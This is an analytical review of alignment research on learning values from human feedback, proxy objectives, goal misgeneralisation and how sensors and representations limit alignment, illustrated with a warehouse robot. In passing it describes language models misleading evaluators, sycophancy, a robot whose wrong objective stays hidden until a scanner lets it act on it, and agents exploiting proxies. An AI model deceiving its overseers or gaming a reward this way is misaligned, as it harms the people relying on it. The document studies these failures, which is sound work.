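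Suppose a warehouse owner cares about whether a crate is broken and whether it is late. If the owner never suspects a breakage, a system can't learn from their feedback how much breakages matter to them. But if a rattle makes the owner think a crate is 30% likely to be broken, a system that knows this can divide the resulting drop in the owner's rating by 0.3 to find the weight they give to a breakage. This works whether or not the crate was really broken.

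Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the features people believe they see. People's beliefs can therefore be wrong, as long as they vary enough. The condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about the weights.

Lang and Forré discuss a case from 2017 that shows how this might help. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it was holding the ball. A system that knew about the mistake could have credited the reward to grasping. Lang and Forré also cite more recent experiments in which language models misled people who had limited time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

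The main difficulty is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré show that an exact model of a person's beliefs isn't necessary if a broader model can represent everything the exact one could and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### How much a single judgment can convey

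Even a person who sees everything can convey only limited information in each judgment. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as a two-stage communication channel. What the person wants shapes a judgment, and the judgment shapes the feedback. The channel's capacity C is the most information that can pass through the narrower stage, averaged over contexts.

Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want. Each has a suitable action, with a loss of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao assumes that no action suits more than one of these targets, so that its loss for all the others is at least ε + Δ. Then for any learning method,

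expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. This follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify one of M possibilities from a given amount of information. With 1,024 possible targets, ε = 0, Δ = 1 and a capacity of 3 bits, the expected loss is at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a capacity of at least 8 bits.

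The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot overcome the limit. But in the model, each example has a new, independent target, and the system gets only one feedback signal about it. If an owner's values stay the same, a robot can ask about them repeatedly. Four answers of 3 bits each could carry up to 12 bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 targets, and the bound would fall to zero. The result therefore limits what a system can learn from one signal, and repeated questions may get around it. More answers won't help if they all omit the same thing, as when an owner never suspects a breakage, but that problem comes from what the owner sees, not from the channel's capacity.

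The assumption that each action suits only one target is also strong, since an action that suits one person often suits another with similar values. Cao says this assumption has to be checked for each task. Cao also suggests that AI systems become sycophantic when training continues after they have extracted all the useful information from feedback, and they begin to fit its quirks. The bound is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

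### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, allows the parties to exchange as many messages as they like and asks how much they must communicate. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. The agents have agreed when, for every objective, any two of their expected values differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi's general lower bound is that, in the worst case, this takes on the order of

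M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent the agents are. Twice as many objectives therefore require twice as much communication. Nayebi derives higher bounds for narrower kinds of exchange. In one, messages change beliefs only gradually and the agents first have to establish shared prior beliefs in a particular way. The term log(1/ε) then becomes Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start.

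The general bound is modest for a moderate number of objectives. If one person and one AI system have to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.001, the bound is roughly 10,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, which is less than a page of text. It becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is exponentially large, for instance because every possible situation needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small set of values for AI systems rather than try to encode every value.

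The dependence on the number of agents is less well established. The factor N² comes from counting pairs of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. For example, if the objective is the average of numbers that the agents hold privately, each agent can send its number to a coordinator, which sends back the average. The total communication then grows only in proportion to N.

Rare events are a more practical concern. Nayebi considers agents that must learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples, and constructs cases in which the number of samples they need is proportional to 1/ν, where ν is the difference between their beliefs. If two agents' beliefs differ by one part in a million because they disagree about a very rare hazard, they may need around a million samples to discover the difference. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations that matter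 most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

Agreement in this sense also differs from outcome alignment. If neither the robot nor the owner can see inside the crates, they may already agree that fast handling is worth −10 on average and slow handling 4, yet the owner still gets at most 4. A worker who answers one yes-or-no question per crate raises that to 6 without conveying any general values, but someone must then stay by the belt whenever the robot is working.

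## Whether a richer representation makes an agent more aligned

The worker by the belt helps the owner because the worker sees what is in the crates and wants what the owner wants. A scanner would let the robot see the contents, but it would not change the robot's objective. The bound on merged states implies that finer distinctions never lower V_Z, the value of the attainable policy that is best for the owner. But the robot follows the policy that is best by its own objective.

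Suppose someone mixes up the labels in the training data, and the robot ends up with these payoffs:

| The robot's own payoff | Sturdy crate | Fragile crate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast handling | −12 | +10 |
| Slow handling | +1 | +1 |

Without a sensor, the robot's average payoff is −1 for fast handling and 1 for slow handling. It handles every crate slowly and the owner gets 4, which is the most that any robot could earn without telling the crates apart. Nothing in its behaviour distinguishes it from a robot with the owner's own table. Then the owner installs a perfect scanner. The robot starts handling the fragile crates fast and the sturdy ones slowly, which raises its own average payoff from 1 to 5.5. The owner gets

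½ × 4 + ½ × (−30) = −13

The scanner raised the best attainable value from 4 to 7 and lowered the actual value by 17.

Even a sensor that is often wrong would do harm. Once the sensor's accuracy, q, exceeds about 59%, this robot goes fast whenever the label is "fragile", and the owner gets 7 − 20q. At 60% accuracy that is −5. A robot with the owner's table would ignore a sensor this inaccurate.

### When more information is safe

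Let A_Z(r) be the value the owner gets from a robot that maximises the payoff r using the representation Z. It can never exceed V_Z. If r is the owner's own table, perhaps multiplied by a positive number or with a constant added, then A_Z(r) equals V_Z, and a finer representation cannot hurt. For other payoffs, the bound on merged states guarantees only that the average of r will not fall. The owner's value may go up, down or nowhere:

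| Robot's payoff (fast with sturdy, fast with fragile, slow) | Owner's value without a scanner | With a perfect scanner |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −30, +4 (the owner's table) | 4 | 7 |
| +5, −50, 0 (too cautious) | 4 | 7 |
| +1, +1, 0 (crates per hour) | −10 | −10 |
| −12, +10, +1 (mixed-up labels) | 4 | −13 |

The cautious robot's table has the wrong numbers, but the robot still acts correctly with the scanner because the table ranks the right action first for each kind of crate. With a 90% sensor, it would weigh a gain of 5 against a loss of 50, handle everything slowly and earn the owner 4 instead of 5. An agent that sees the state only needs its objective to rank the actions correctly, but if it is unsure of the state, the magnitudes must also be roughly right. A richer representation can therefore make up for some errors in the objective.

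An owner who doesn't know which objective the robot has can still decide whether to buy the scanner. Suppose the owner thinks the robot has the right table with probability p and the mixed-up one otherwise. The scanner then gives 7p − 13(1 − p) = 20p − 13 on average, compared with 4 for leaving the robot blind, so it is worth installing only if p is above 0.85. The same formula applies to a robot with the right table whose sensor is right with probability p, because a robot with reversed goals treats each crate as one with reversed readings would.

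### One bad value in a world the agent sees completely

The mixed-up table is wrong about both kinds of crate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how small an error in an agent's value function can still lead to disaster when that function covers every state of the world. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function g is close enough to the human value function f, and then let it optimise the world.

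Their *optimiser* is any rule that turns a starting probability distribution over states into a new one, given a target g and an amount of optimising power k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the average of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states where g is close to its maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, gives state x a probability proportional to p(x)e^(kg(x)), where p is the starting distribution. A value function g is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the average human value in the limit is η or below. It is *catastrophic* if that average falls to the lowest human value that any state allows.

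In the simplest version the world has finitely many states, with values from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable), and training guarantees that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that sets two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
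| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four are equally likely at first, the average human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimiser with this target lowers this average to about 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50, even though the agent correctly predicts that the trains will crash.

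Cross and colleagues prove that if people value every state below 1, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass the test whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states. They construct g by copying f and changing only the value of the worst state to 1, so a single error is enough. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so training that guaranteed agreement on 99.9% of them would still allow a catastrophic error.

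The result depends partly on the scale having a maximum of 1. If people valued "both go straight" at that maximum, the crash could at best tie with it, and a catastrophic g would have to give both states the wrong value. In general, when f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g must give the wrong value to every perfect state and at least one other. Even a tie would leave the agent indifferent between the best outcome and a crash, so this requirement is less reassuring than it sounds.

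This protection is absent in a continuous world, where the test requires f and g to be within α of each other except on a set of states with probability below β. However small α and β are, Cross and colleagues can build a catastrophic g that passes, roughly by adding a spike to f at the worst state and making it so narrow that the states it covers have total probability below β.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

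An obvious reply is that an agent which cares about everything people care about would not have such a perverse spike. The best-known theorem on the subject, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, is about proxies that ignore some attribute. Neth calls these *subset proxies* in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) and points out other kinds. A proxy may include every feature but combine them too simply, as when someone who doesn't know how much two features matter just adds them up. Or it may use a different feature that tends to accompany the one people care about.

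Cross and colleagues take up the first suggestion. Their *tradeoff proxy* increases with every attribute that people value, and can be wrong only about how much of one is worth how much of another. They describe a restaurant agent that has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and values both. With some numbers added, suppose the budget allows three plans:

| Meals | Satisfaction | Owner's value (meals + 50 × satisfaction) | Proxy (meals + 10 × satisfaction) |
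|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 550 | 190 |
| 200 | 6 | 500 | 260 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The agent picks the third plan, which the owner likes least. It has all the facts and the right list of concerns.

When the set of possible attribute levels is bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some undominated state is worth η or less to people. (A state is undominated if no other possible state has more of one attribute and no less of the rest.) For example, if the restaurant could also throw its ingredients away and serve nobody, the owner would get 0, but no tradeoff proxy would rank that plan highest, because every other plan is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Including every attribute therefore limits the losses, to an extent that depends on how bad the worst undominated state is.

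Neth also thinks the condition behind the theorem on omitted attributes is the wrong one. It excludes any human utility with a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can fail under such a utility too, and meeting it doesn't establish that anyone ends up worse off than they started. Neth's example has two goods, x and y. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

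Neth proposes a more modest condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It seems plausible for most things people value, but Neth stresses that it concerns only the long run and does not show how soon the decline begins.

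### Existence and likelihood

These theorems show that a disastrous objective can pass a certain test, but none gives the probability that training would produce such an objective. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spiked function in their proof as "not particularly natural". Estimating the probability would require a prior over the value functions that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so a general appeal to simplicity isn't enough to determine the prior.

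Small errors can also take forms other than spikes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that is correct except that it also rewards a useful step towards the goal. In a warehouse version, a robot receives a reward of 100 for each shipment and needs 100 steps to complete one, for an average of 1 per step. Its designers add a reward of 5 per step for being at the charging station, because a charged robot ships more. The robot then stays at the charging station forever. People often mistake a means for an end, and a richer representation would not correct that error.

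Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to go beyond existence by asking how much information about human values a safe objective must contain. They compare two agents. One knows nothing about its environment or about what people want, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The other knows its environment thoroughly and maximises an arbitrary objective. Marklund and colleagues expect the knowledgeable agent to do far more damage, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. A capable agent with a fixed proxy avoids catastrophe only if the proxy carries at least

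(1/p) × d

bits of information about the true values. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and d measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve.

If the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then d is about 2.3 and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement is prohibitive, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But their formula uses roughly the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is only 20 if one outcome in a million is safe. The requirement is astronomical only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or p is astronomically small. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals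 nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that it makes little difference. Their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none is. If some could be attainable when others were not, large groups would be much easier to reach and the requirement would shrink.

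Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits are available, some proxy beats uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early, and Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Limiting what the agent learns is like leaving the scanner out of a robot whose objective is suspect, and it has the same drawback, since an agent that knows less can also achieve less.

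### Seeing the right feature and pursuing another

Experiments give a better idea of which wrong objectives agents actually acquire. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In an early example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The coin was on the screen in both cases, but during training, getting the coin and going right had led to the same rewards.

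A more recent paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), examines how such goals arise. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, which each agent saw in full as a colour image. For instance, an agent trained to reach a red cross, with no other object present, could earn the same reward by seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. Most agents then had a second round of training with another object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

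The agents chose fairly consistently, although their training had not specified how to choose. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape tended to influence choices more than colour, and agents favoured crosses most strongly. An agent kept valuing the features of its object from the first round even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change the final preferences considerably.

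All these agents received the same kind of image, so differences in input do not explain why they pursued different things. A network might have learned to discard colour internally, but a more detailed image would not have restored it. The mazes are deliberately simple. Brown and Young point out that today's language models also go through several stages of training, but they don't test whether the same patterns hold in those models.

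*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to how rarely training includes situations in which the two goals call for different actions. Suppose they do so for one training crate in 1,000, and pursuing the wrong goal then loses 34. The average loss is 0.034 per crate, so a training method that stops within 0.05 of the best average may well settle on the wrong goal. A method that minimises the largest regret in any situation would instead count the full 34. The paper proves that approximately maximising expected value is vulnerable to this error when such situations are rare enough, and that approximately minimising the worst expected regret is robust to it. The robust method changes the training objective without improving the agent's senses, but it requires that such situations be available for training.

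Such errors matter more when an agent is more capable. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective, even without deliberate deception.

### The case for leaving things out

If Brown and Young's designers had wanted crosses of any colour, they could have given the agents black-and-white silhouettes, because an agent that never sees colour cannot learn to pursue it. Leaving out an irrelevant feature does not lower V_Z, and it removes one way for learning to go wrong.

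*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) develops a related argument about learning. Its main example is the children's game of hot and cold. An agent searches an endless grid for a hidden goal, and after each step it learns only whether it has moved closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is then tested from much further away. The agent represents its state as the last k steps of its history.

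When starting 50 steps from the goal, an agent that remembers four steps makes far fewer mistakes than one that remembers one or two, but agents that remember more than four do worse. Four steps are enough to work out which way to go, and the same short sequences occur both near the goal and far from it. Longer sequences come closer to recording an exact position, so the agent repeatedly encounters histories it never saw in training and acts at random.

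Mustakim and Lehnert derive a bound on the loss in the new task that contains both effects. With few internal states, the agent merges histories that call for different actions. With many, it reaches states about which it has learned nothing. For n internal states and T steps of training, the second effect contributes a term of

(n − 1) / (T + n − 1)

After 1,000 steps this is about 0.9% for 10 states and 50% for 1,001 states. The total falls and then rises as n grows. The calculation assumes that the patterns of state visits in training and testing are each drawn at random from all possible patterns. Real tasks may be more or less alike than that.

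They conclude that a small set of internal states is necessary for this kind of generalisation, but their evidence doesn't show that. Their result is an upper bound on the loss, and the bound can rise without the loss rising. In the experiment, the agents with long memories fail because they look up each history in a table and can't treat a new history as similar to an old one. An agent that remembered ten steps could act on only the last four, so its V_Z is at least as high as that of an agent that remembers four. The longer memory instead worsens the policy the agent learns from limited experience. That is a serious problem when mistakes in new situations do a lot of harm, but more varied training or a better learning method could reduce it, whereas no amount of training can recover a distinction that the representation has lost. The bound is also defined in terms of the agent's reward,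 and if that reward is wrong, a compact representation helps the agent to pursue the wrong thing over longer distances.

What an agent can safely leave out of its state representation depends on its goal. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, build this into their definition of a state. They note that a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* if the agent finds them equally good, so telic states leave out differences that don't matter to the goal.

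They applied the idea to rats choosing between two wells that delivered sugar water in different amounts and after different delays. The goals they inferred from the rats' choices gave more weight to short delays and large amounts than the goals they fitted to simulated animals choosing at random. They display reaction times for one rat, and these varied with the inferred telic state but not consistently with the number of trials. These results show that the framework can describe behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the rats' own representations discard everything else.

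On this view, a bad representation can be a symptom of a bad goal. A robot that values only crates moved per hour is indifferent to whether their contents are intact or broken, so its telic states merge the two cases, even if its scanner detects the difference. But the right telic states don't guarantee the right goal. A robot that wanted to do its owner as much harm as possible would have the same telic states as the owner, because two agents with exactly opposite preferences are indifferent between the same things.

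A representation fitted to one goal can also hinder an agent when the goal changes. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) recommend "deliberate ignorance", but they also show that an agent can ignore too much. Their agent wanders along a line for 30 steps, and its goal is to finish in a region centred at 2 while avoiding one centred at −2. It can change its policy only a little at a time. When the centre of the target region moves to 2.5, no single change gives the agent a policy that counts as reaching the region. Splitting one of the agent's states in two gives it an intermediate target, and it can then reach the new goal in two changes. They find that, in general, finer representations make more of an agent's goals reachable.

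People's values and circumstances also change. Fast handling may be best for every crate while the owner packs them in enough foam. If the owner stops using that much foam, a robot that merges the two kinds of crate begins to lose 3 per crate, even if it learns of the change at once.

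## Choosing observations and representations before the learning algorithm

Retraining could help that robot if its earlier training merged the two kinds of crate, but not if its camera did.

### Where an agent loses a distinction

Information about the state passes through several stages before it can affect an action. Designers decide how most of these stages work before anyone picks a learning algorithm.

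| Stage | What determines it | Can a different learning algorithm change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and other inputs | The designers' choice of equipment and data, and physics | No |
| Hand-chosen features | Software that designers write to summarise the inputs | No, though the designers can rewrite it |
| Memory and architecture | Designers' decisions about what the agent can store and compute | It can change what the agent stores, but not how much |
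| Learned encoding | Training data, training objective and algorithm | Yes |

Suppose a scanner produces an image that separates sturdy crates from fragile ones perfectly. To save bandwidth, the designers' software reduces each image to a label that is right 90% of the time. A neural network then trains to move as many crates per hour as possible, and since the label never affects that rate, the network learns to ignore it. The best value per crate that any policy could attain falls at two of the stages:

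| Information available | Best value for the owner |
|---|---|
| Scanner image | 7 |
| Label | 5 |
| Network's encoding | 4 |

A different training objective could recover the last 1 without changing the equipment. Recovering the other 2 would require new software to summarise the image. If the scanner had been right only 90% of the time, neither remedy could raise the value above 5.

### What no encoder can recover

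The *data-processing inequality* expresses this limit in terms of information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let S be the state, O everything the agent receives and Z an encoding that the agent computes from O. Then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; O)

The proof splits the information in O and Z together in two ways:

I(S; O) + I(S; Z | O) = I(S; Z) + I(S; O | Z)

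The second term on the left is zero, because something computed from O adds no information about S once O is known. The last term on the right is the information that the encoder discards, which can't be negative. A camera image of a closed crate contains 0 bits about fragility, so every encoding of the image does too, however large the network. A sensor with 80% accuracy provides about 0.28 bits, and no encoding of one reading can contain more.

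Software that sharpens blurred photographs can use what it learned about labels in general to help the robot interpret an illegible one, but it adds no evidence about that particular label beyond what is in the photograph. It might produce a picture that clearly reads GLASS, but the letters come partly from the photograph and partly from other labels in its training data. If most of those said GLASS, the software might also produce GLASS from a blurred photograph of a sack of GRASS seed. A shipping list that mentioned the crate would add evidence, but it would count as another input.

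An encoder can also make information easier to use without adding any. The robot arm, for example, learned to reach when given positions in space but not when given joint angles. The inequality doesn't measure ease of use, so it doesn't rule out encodings that are much easier to learn from.

An agent's inputs limit how aligned it can be, whatever learning algorithm it uses. If the agent learns an encoding of those inputs, the limit also depends on the algorithm, because training determines how much of the inputs' information the agent keeps.

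### From information to reward

Bits are a poor guide to value on their own, so an engineer choosing a sensor needs a link between information and reward. Majumdar and colleagues provide one for rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bound for a single decision combines two quantities:

- R⊥ is the best expected reward from an action chosen without observing anything.
- I(o; s) is the mutual information between the observation and the state.

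The bound also needs a measure of how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities. It is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. Its inverse, kl⁻¹(q | c), is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which kl(p‖q) is at most c. Theorem 1 states that the best expected reward R* of any policy satisfies

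R* ≤ kl⁻¹(R⊥ | I(o; s))

If the sensor provides no information, the bound equals R⊥. More information from the sensor or a higher R⊥ can raise the bound but cannot lower it.

One way to understand the theorem is to imagine someone shuffling the sensor's readings among the crates. The shuffled readings carry no information about the crates, so no policy can earn more than R⊥ on average. The mutual information is exactly the KL divergence between the real and shuffled pairings of crates with readings. Acting on a reading and collecting a reward is a form of processing, and processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The mutual information therefore limits how far the average reward in the real warehouse can exceed R⊥.

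The theorem also holds for other measures of divergence if the engineer uses the same one in both places. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the *f-divergence* of P from Q is the average of f(P/Q) under Q, and KL is the case f(x) = x log x. Each choice of f gives a valid bound, so an engineer can calculate several and use the lowest.

For a task of T steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the end. Take any fixed sequence of earlier actions, and let B_{t+1} be the bound for everything after the present step, with B_T = 0. Without this step's observation, the robot could earn at most

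N_t = max_a (E[r_t(s_t, a)] + B_{t+1})

Dividing by the number of steps left puts this on the scale from 0 to 1. The inverse then allows for what the observation could add:

B_t = (T − t) × kl⁻¹(N_t / (T − t) | I(o_t; s_t))

The final result, B_0, is an upper bound on the total reward of any policy. The calculation has to consider every sequence of actions, which is feasible for five left-or-right moves (32 sequences) but not for 20 steps with ten possible actions at each. It also requires a finite list of actions and an accurate model of the sensor.

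### Lava, a falling ball and obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues test the bound on three tasks. In the first, a robot in a row of five cells has to reach the goal in the third cell and avoid the lava in the fifth. It is equally likely to start in any of the first four cells, and it can't leave the goal or the lava once there. At each of five steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

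The robot hardly needs a sensor for this. It can reach the goal from every starting cell by moving left, then right, then right again, because it stays where it is if it tries to go left from the first cell. This plan averages 3.425, compared with 4.1 for a robot with full sight. The bound for a sensor that reports cells at random is 3.5, which is at most 0.075 above what the robot can achieve without a sensor. Calculating the bound takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for the exact optimum.

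Among the standard f-divergences compared, total variation gives the lowest bounds for inaccurate sensors, and the Neyman χ² divergence gives the lowest for more accurate ones. Searching numerically for the best f at each level of accuracy tightens the bound further.

In the second task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball for five steps. Its reward at each step is 1 when it is directly beneath the ball and falls to 0 at a distance of half a metre. The ball is equally likely to drift either way, so no plan that ignores sensor readings works well. A controller with perfect readings scored higher than any controller could with a sensor whose error in horizontal position has a standard deviation of half a metre, so software could not make up for that much noise.

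The third task is closer to the real decision of choosing which sensor to buy. A robot has to get past six randomly placed obstacles by choosing one of ten manoeuvres, using a depth sensor that measures distance along several rays. The reward is 1 for a safe passage and 0 for a collision, so the expected reward is the probability of a safe passage. With five rays, the upper bound on that probability is 0.79, calculated from random samples with 95% confidence. Any software limited to this sensor and the same manoeuvres will therefore collide at least 21% of the time. A neural network using 50 rays reached about 0.86, which means it collided about 14% of the time. Similarly, a network whose sensor had a range of 1.5 metres beat the bound for a range of 0.9 metres.

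### A bound that is too loose for the crates

The bound is much less useful for the crates. Adding 30 to every value in the owner's table and then dividing the result by 40 gives a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, slow handling is worth 0.85, so R⊥ is 0.85, and full sight is worth 0.925. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Sensor accuracy | Mutual information | KL bound | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
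| 50% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 1 | 0.875 |

Even for the 60% sensor, the bound is about 6.7 on the owner's scale, although the sensor is worthless and the true limit is 4. Above about 61% accuracy, the bound exceeds the value of full sight, which is also a valid limit and is easy to calculate. The Neyman divergence lowers the bounds for 60% and 80% only slightly, to about 0.91 and 0.97.

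The bound is loose because R⊥ and the mutual information omit too much about the task. Consider another task with two equally likely states, where each of two actions earns 1 in one state and 0.7 in the other. Without a sensor, either action averages 0.85, as slow handling does with the crates. But following a 60% sensor now earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

Both tasks have the same R⊥ and the same mutual information. Any bound that depends only on these two numbers is the same for both tasks, so it can't be below 0.88 for the crates either. It can't reflect that smashing a fragile crate is far worse than wasting time on a sturdy one.

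A low bound can therefore rule a sensor out, but a high bound is no evidence that the sensor is good enough. An owner who needs at least 6.8 per crate can use the bound to reject the 60% sensor. An owner who needs 5 would have to calculate the optimum directly, which is easy for crates but may be impossible for a robot among obstacles.

The bound also takes the reward as given. If the reward is crates moved per hour, the bound implies that the robot needs no sensor.

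### Adding the feature that matters most

Haug and colleagues propose TRGREEDY, an algorithm for choosing which features to add when a learner's features differ from the teacher's. They define teaching risk as how much the true reward can differ, at most, because of a difference the learner can't see. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that reduces this risk the most, and the learner then trains to match the teacher's demonstrations in its enlarged set of features.

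Suppose the owner cares about punctual deliveries, intact contents and a quiet warehouse, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The robot's only feature is punctuality, so its teaching risk is √(4/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.75. A feature for breakages would lower the risk to 0.33, while one for noise would lower it only to 0.67, so the algorithm adds the breakage feature first.

If the teacher could add any feature, it would need only one: the weighted sum of everything the owner values, which amounts to telling the robot the true reward. Haug and colleagues assume instead that the teacher can only choose features from a fixed list, since sensors are limited and people can explain only fairly simple concepts.

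The paper compares three ways of choosing which features to teach in 100 random grids, each with 100 true features and 70 that the teacher could add. TRGREEDY did significantly better than choosing at random. PERFGREEDY, which simulates the learner's training with each candidate feature and picks the one that gives the best result, did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. In a smaller grid with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually began with the feature for one of the very good cells.

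PERFGREEDY's small advantage may arise because teaching risk doesn't account for what the agent can change. If every crate arrives in enough foam, no policy affects breakages, but TRGREEDY would still add the breakage detector first. TRGREEDY's greater weakness as an alignment method is that the teacher must know the true weights. It can help an owner who already knows what matters choose a sensor, but it can't reveal a concern the owner hasn't mentioned.

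### Noticing that a feature is missing

Often nobody knows in advance which feature the agent lacks. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes two common approaches to features, neither of which handles this problem well. Designers can specify features by hand, which makes learning efficient, but they can't list everything a future user might care about. Or a deep network can learn features from task demonstrations, but this takes a lot of data, and the features may not carry over to other tasks.

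Bobu and Peng recommend that people teach the representation first and the task afterwards. One method is the *feature trace*, in which a person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to the far end of the table. Feature traces have produced more robust rewards than asking people to give each state a number, and they take far less effort. The person must still know which feature is missing, and the robot's inputs must contain it, so feature traces could not teach the warehouse robot fragility from pictures of closed crates.

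The robot can also look for signs that its features are inadequate. A standard model assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a high β means they nearly always choose the best action and β = 0 means they choose at random. The robot estimates β along with the reward. If no reward it can express with its features explains the person's behaviour, the estimate of β is low. The robot can then ignore the behaviour, learn from it cautiously, or stop and ask for help.

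Suppose an owner slows the arm for half of a set of crates that look identical to the robot. The best estimate of β is then zero, whether the owner can see which crates are fragile or is merely careless, because both would produce the same data. Bobu and Peng list this confusion between a missing feature and human error as one of three unsolved difficulties. Presenting the same crate twice could help distinguish the two, because a careless owner might treat it differently the second time.

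The robot may also have the right feature but have learned it badly, in which case it needs more data on that feature rather than a new feature. The hardest problem to detect may be a wrong feature that still explains the person's behaviour. If every fragile crate so far has also been heavy, weight explains every correction and β looks high, so the robot has no reason to ask for help until a light, fragile crate arrives.

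### Asking about a neglected feature

Demonstrations can leave a feature's importance unclear even when the robot's representation includes it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

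In this model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature only through β_i × θ_i, where θ_i is how much the person cares about the feature and β_i is how consistently they attend to it. Someone who cares a lot but attends little can therefore produce the same demonstrations as someone who cares little but attends closely. If β_i is zero, the demonstrations provide no information about θ_i.

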